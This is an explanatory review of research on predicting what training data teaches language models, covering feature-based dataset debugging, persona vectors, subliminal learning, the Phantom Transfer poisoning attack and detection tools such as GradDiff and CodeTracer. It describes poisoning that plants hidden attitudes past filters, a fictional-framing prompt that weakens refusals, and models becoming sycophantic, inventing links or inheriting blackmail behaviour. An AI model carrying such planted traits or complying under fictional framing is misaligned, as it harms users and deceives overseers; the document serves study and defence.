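Knowing when an ability appears during training can help researchers choose which checkpoints to study. OLMo-7B reached 80% accuracy on facts about places by step 25,000, but needed until step 70,000 for facts whose answers are people's names, so the earliest checkpoints would be of little use for studying how it learns to recall company bosses. The timing may not hold for other kinds of training. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) taught new facts to models that had already been pretrained. The share of attention heads that move information to the answer rose from almost zero, while the share that handle relations fell, until both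 levelled off. Hakimi and colleagues saw relation heads become more common, but the two studies define these roles differently.

Researchers can find when features form during training, as they can for attention heads, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) study this development in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to see which features persist across checkpoints and which exist at only one. A crosscoder describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. In Pythia, features that detected particular tokens gave way to features for broader grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had stopped improving, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to when a model's internals have stopped changing. Crosscoders also worked less well for checkpoints far apart in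 training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features in two sizes of Pythia, but leaves open whether their timing is the same in other models or corpora.

Knowing when a component appeared during training isn't enough to identify the text responsible. The checkpoints Hakimi and colleagues used are about 20 billion tokens apart, and a component that appears between two of them could depend on any of that text or on something the model learned earlier. Hakimi and colleagues also didn't disable the heads to confirm their roles, because that would have taken too much compute for 40 checkpoints. A researcher could test the link by restarting training from the earlier checkpoint with some of the text removed, as Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did for arithmetic, and checking whether the component still appears.

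## Predicting what a dataset will teach by reading it through a model

Once researchers have found features inside a model, they can use them to examine text the model hasn't trained on yet. They run the new examples through the model, record which features activate, and infer what training on those examples would strengthen or weaken. If the inference is right, a developer can fix a dataset before training on it. The main experiments so far are on post-training, where the datasets are small enough to examine in full and the model already has the features.

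### Preference pairs

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) studied Dolci, the open post-training data behind Olmo 3. Dolci includes about 260,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such pairs to make the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. Before DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers.

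Goodfire, the company behind the research, has a commercial interest in the result. Its post *Predictive Data Debugging* promotes Silico, a product that includes these tools.

A preference pair records which response is better but not why. In theory, the ideal result of training on preferences is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$ are the probabilities that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, and $r$ is the reward implied by the preferences. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. $K$ is the same for every response to a given prompt.

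Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. Suppose chosen responses tend to be more helpful and to contain more web links, so that links contribute 1 to the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of a response with links by $e^2$, or about 7.4, compared with an otherwise identical response without them, so the model learns to add links whether or not anyone wanted them.

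### Turning pairs into feature differences

To find such concepts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with SFT and trained a sparse autoencoder on its layer 24 activations. Autoencoder features are often very narrow, so they grouped features that tend to be active together.

For each pair $i$ and feature $g$, let $c_{ig}$ and $r_{ig}$ be how often the feature fires on the chosen and rejected responses. The difference for a group of features $R_m$ is

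$$u_{im} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{ig} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{ig} > \tau]\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold. Suppose a group has four features for web links. If the chosen response activates three of them and the rejected response activates one, the difference is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

The researchers also sorted the pairs by what their responses were about. They used the total activity in both responses, so the sorting ignored which one was chosen. They then calculated

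$$\Delta_{km} = \text{mean of } u_{im} \text{ in cluster } k\ -\ \text{mean of } u_{im} \text{ elsewhere}$$

If $u$ averages 0.3 for pairs about sensitive personal topics and 0.1 for all other pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer, which would activate more features of every kind. The researchers kept only results with the same sign in two halves of the data.

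This global view can miss a behaviour that the data rewards only for certain prompts. For example, more refusals among the chosen responses could be good if the prompts are dangerous but bad if they ask for ordinary advice. The researchers therefore added a local view, in which they grouped the prompts by their features and compared the chosen and rejected responses within each group.

### What the R² of 0.9 compares

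To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO training. For each group of features, they compared the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data with the change in the model's responses. A straight line through the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes in the global view (R² = 0.9) and 58% in the local view (R² = 0.58). Many prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

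The higher figure is impressive, but the prediction was fairly easy. DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen responses, and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so we would expect the model's responses to become more like the chosen ones. The prediction and the measured outcome also relied on the same features. A comparison with a simpler predictor, such as the difference in word counts between chosen and rejected responses, would show how much the features add. The R² measures how well the method predicts changes in how often features fire, so it does not directly show whether the method can predict changes in capability, such as scores on mathematics or science.

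The researchers did check some predictions without relying on features. They predicted from the data that DPO would make the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and standard tests using harmful requests confirmed this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Goodfire, the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the change was an improvement.

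### What the pairs taught, and what could be undone

Many of the pairs that weakened refusals present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the prompt describes a world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in some substance. The chosen response plays along, while the rejected one refuses. This table lists the main behaviours the researchers found in the data and then tried to prevent.

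| Behaviour after DPO | Pattern in the pairs | Result of the best intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with more harmful requests | Chosen responses accept a fictional framing | More refusals of harmful requests, with most of DPO's accuracy gains kept |
| Adds links on sensitive topics, nearly all invented | Chosen responses contain more links | Fewer links, but still more than before DPO |
| Praises users for nonsensical physics ideas | Chosen responses adopt the user's framing | No statistically reliable reduction |
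| Writes crude fan fiction | Chosen responses write the scene; rejected ones decline | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Names the benchmark a question came from | Responses contain details of benchmarks | No statistically reliable reduction |

The most consistent intervention for refusals was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

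Here $s$ measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A large enough $\lambda$ can teach the model the opposite of what the data would teach it, whereas filtering can only remove the lesson.

The formula assumes that concepts are independent, which they often aren't. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. Autoencoder features targeted single styles more precisely but reduced them less, perhaps because separate features respond to bold text in different contexts.

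The fan fiction shows another limit, which is that a developer who reads only the next dataset will miss tendencies from earlier training that it could amplify. The researchers removed the matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a substantially larger set of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that other pairs in the preference data amplified a tendency the model had already acquired.

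### The planted goblins

The researchers also planted behaviours in the data, so they knew exactly what had caused them. In one test, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new preference pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to benchmark questions. Reward shaping, activation steering, token filtering and a prompt that asked for the behaviour during training all reduced this substantially.

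The experiment in the paper is good evidence that the researchers can suppress a behaviour they already know about. They started from a goblin direction that they had built using separate examples with and without the trait. Goodfire presents the test as proof that its tools can find a known problem as well as fix it, but a blind test, in which one team plants a trait and another has to find it, would be better evidence that the tools can find problems.

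### Measuring one trait at a time

The goblin direction came from a method that Anthropic researchers used in 2025 to find persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy. They averaged the activations over responses that express a trait, then subtracted the average for responses that don't.

The resulting vector can score a dataset before fine-tuning. If $a(x,y)$ is the average activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\hat v$ is the trait vector scaled to length 1, the score is

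$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]\cdot \hat v$$

where $y_i$ is the training response and $y'_i$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose the training responses average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own responses already average 2.9, training should change little. If they average 1.2, the model has much more to learn. The researchers reported that the scores correlated strongly with the traits that models showed after fine-tuning.

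This method needs no rejected responses, so it works for ordinary fine-tuning data as well as preference pairs. But someone has to name a trait before the method can measure it. A developer worried about sycophancy could build a vector for it, but nobody would have thought to build one for the fan fiction in Dolci.

### Traits that leave little trace in the text

All of these methods look for a concept in the text, but a model can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't seem to express it. In subliminal learning, researchers give a trait to a teacher model and train a student model on the teacher's output about something else. For example, they tell the teacher that it loves owls and ask it for random numbers. A student trained on these numbers is more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls* (2026) reports that the study, published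 in *Nature* in April 2026, found the same effect with code and mathematical reasoning. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same weights or from closely matched models.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$, and one small training step on the teacher's task moves the teacher by $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

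$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. Suppose the teacher's two weights moved by 0.3 and −0.1, and the output on some unrelated input rises by 1 for each unit of either weight. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.2, so with $\eta = 1$ both of the student's weights rise by 0.2. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two updates is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, which is positive. Because $\delta$ lowered the loss on the teacher's task, a small step of this kind lowers the student's loss on that task too. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, the difference in outputs would reflect much more than $\delta$, and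 the guarantee would no longer hold.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah study small networks that learn to classify handwritten digits. A student trained to imitate its teacher only on random noise can still inherit the teacher's ability to recognise digits, provided both started from the same weights. The inherited trait is a skill rather than a preference, and nobody could have predicted it by looking at the inputs.

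A dataset's gradients may reveal a trait that its text doesn't show. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gave teacher models a trait by adding a steering vector to their activations. It reports that the gradients of the data they generated correlated with that vector, and suggests using this correlation to audit datasets. The check may not work for traits that come from a prompt, since students of prompted teachers did not imitate the steering vectors.

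### Phantom Transfer

Using unrelated models as teacher and student would prevent most subliminal learning, but not the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the subliminal learning procedure to work regardless of which models write the data and train on it. A teacher with a hidden attitude, such as admiration for Stalin, answers ordinary prompts, and a student trained on the answers acquires the attitude. The attack still worked against 11 defences that inspected or changed the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding checks of the model's internals and audits after training.

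Readers of an early version objected that the text did contain clues. The pro-Stalin data, for instance, was full of phrases about "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers argue that these overt examples do not seem to explain the transfer. But fainter clues are hard to rule out, because a filter can only remove associations it detects.

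### GhostBusters

Phantom Transfer is a useful test because researchers know which trait is in the data and have clean responses for comparison. In *GhostBusters*, published on 26 November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used it to test GradDiff, an unsupervised method that searches for the trait without being given a description of it. They were motivated by cases in which student models inherited negative emotion, blackmail or political censorship from their teachers, even after filters had removed the obvious examples.

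GradDiff compares the gradients from the poisoned and clean responses, while a rival method, ActDiff, compares their activations. The two can give different answers because an activation reflects what the text contains, while a gradient reflects how training on it would change the model. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. A phrase that the model already predicts with 99% probability may strongly activate a feature, but its gradient is a fiftieth of what it would be at 50%.

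The detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they should be read with some caution. The researchers used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student, with four targets: Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. GradDiff returned features labelled as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. ActDiff's labels were less clearly related to the targets.

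GradDiff found the right subject each time, though a reader couldn't tell from the label "Soviet history" that the model will admire Stalin. The labels also suggest that the trait was at least partly visible, since anyone can recognise British spelling once they know to look for it. The comparison paired every poisoned response with a clean one. A developer with a suspicious dataset wouldn't have these clean responses and would need another model to write substitutes.

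The researchers also tried to choose which documents to replace, this time knowing the target. They compared MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, with a language model acting as a judge and a new method called SwapMagic. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned the target, which was 63% with all the poisoned data.

| How documents were chosen | After replacing 1% of the poisoned documents with clean ones | After swapping poisoned documents into half of a clean set |
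|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

If these figures are right, half of the poisoned documents can have the full effect or none, depending on which half. But derivatives through one training run may identify documents that matter only in that run, as happened with MAGIC's scores for single blocks of arithmetic. A developer would want to know whether the replaced documents still made a difference when training was restarted with the data in a different order.

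According to Barlark, the researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, because the effects of small changes to its training run are unusually easy to estimate. Their methods were slow and expensive, and their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

### When a language model can simply read the data

A developer could instead ask a language model to read the examples and say what they would teach. Goodfire argues that this language model has to guess what the model being trained will learn, while features measure it directly. However, the company's post doesn't compare the two methods, and using features still involves some guessing, since they show what the model represents but not how much training will change it. The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* also uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to describe what each group of features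 has in common.

Rosser and colleagues accept that a language-model judge can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. Insecure code is a good example. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one harmful completion and looks for the training examples that taught it. GPT-4.1 first summarises the unsafe pattern, leaving out details such as variable names. A search model then picks the 500 most similar files, and GPT-4.1 checks each for the same pattern.

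In tests with a few poisoned files among more than a million ordinary ones, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Each search took about 47 seconds, cost roughly a third of a dollar, and used no gradients. Help Net Security cautions that the unsafe patterns also occur in harmless code, so a low rate of false alarms means little unless the ordinary files included such code.

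CodeTracer had two advantages that a developer often lacks. The bad output to explain was already known, and each poisoned file contained the whole pattern. When both are true, reading the data is clearly the better first step, and retraining without the flagged examples can confirm the result. For a known change in formatting, a developer doesn't even need a language model, because a program can count links or bold text in the chosen and rejected responses.

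Reading works less well when the signal is visible only across many examples. A judge that sees one pair with a link in the chosen response has no reason to flag it. Noticing that links are rewarded more for sensitive topics than elsewhere requires comparing thousands of pairs, and feature groups are one way to organise that comparison. For traits like those in Phantom Transfer, gradient-based methods have done better than a judge, but only in the laboratory setting.

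### From fine-tuning to pretraining

It is less clear whether this approach would predict the skills a model acquires in pretraining. Features describe a dataset in terms of what the model already represents, which suits post-training because post-training mostly amplifies or suppresses existing behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues note that if a behaviour is too rare after SFT, preference training almost certainly can't teach it without damaging other abilities. At the start of pretraining, the weights are random, so the model has no useful features through which to read the data. A more advanced model could supply the features, but they would show what that model detects in the text, which may differ from what a new model would learn from it.

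Pretraining text also has no rejected responses. A researcher would need some other baseline, such as the average document in the corpus or the model's own continuation of each passage. Bhalla and colleagues found the larger set of fan fiction by adapting their method to unpaired SFT data, but this showed only that the stories were in the data. The stages Goodfire wants to cover next include SFT, several later kinds of training, and "mid-training", which comes between pretraining and post-training and is the closest of these to pretraining.

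Skills are also harder to predict from text than styles are. A feature for arithmetic would probably activate on any block of sums, so it could not have separated the helpful blocks from the harmful ones in the MAGIC experiments. Gradients are more useful for this, but they describe only the next small training step, and a skill may take thousands of steps to form.

The calculation above for hidden traits doesn't apply to most pretraining text, because it comes from people, who share no starting weights with the model. It could apply to synthetic text written by an earlier version of the same model, and Phantom Transfer suggests that text from unrelated models can carry traits too. Chauhan and Shah's digit classifiers show that a skill can also pass this way, but their students imitated the teacher's outputs directly, which gives much more information per example than a sentence does.

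Researchers could test the method fairly on a partly trained model. They could take a checkpoint that has just begun to solve arithmetic problems, use its features and gradients to predict which of several corpora would help most, and then train a copy of it on each corpus. They could check a language model's predictions against the same results. Repeating the test at an earlier checkpoint, before the model can solve any of the problems, would show whether the method can predict a new skill or only the growth of an existing one.
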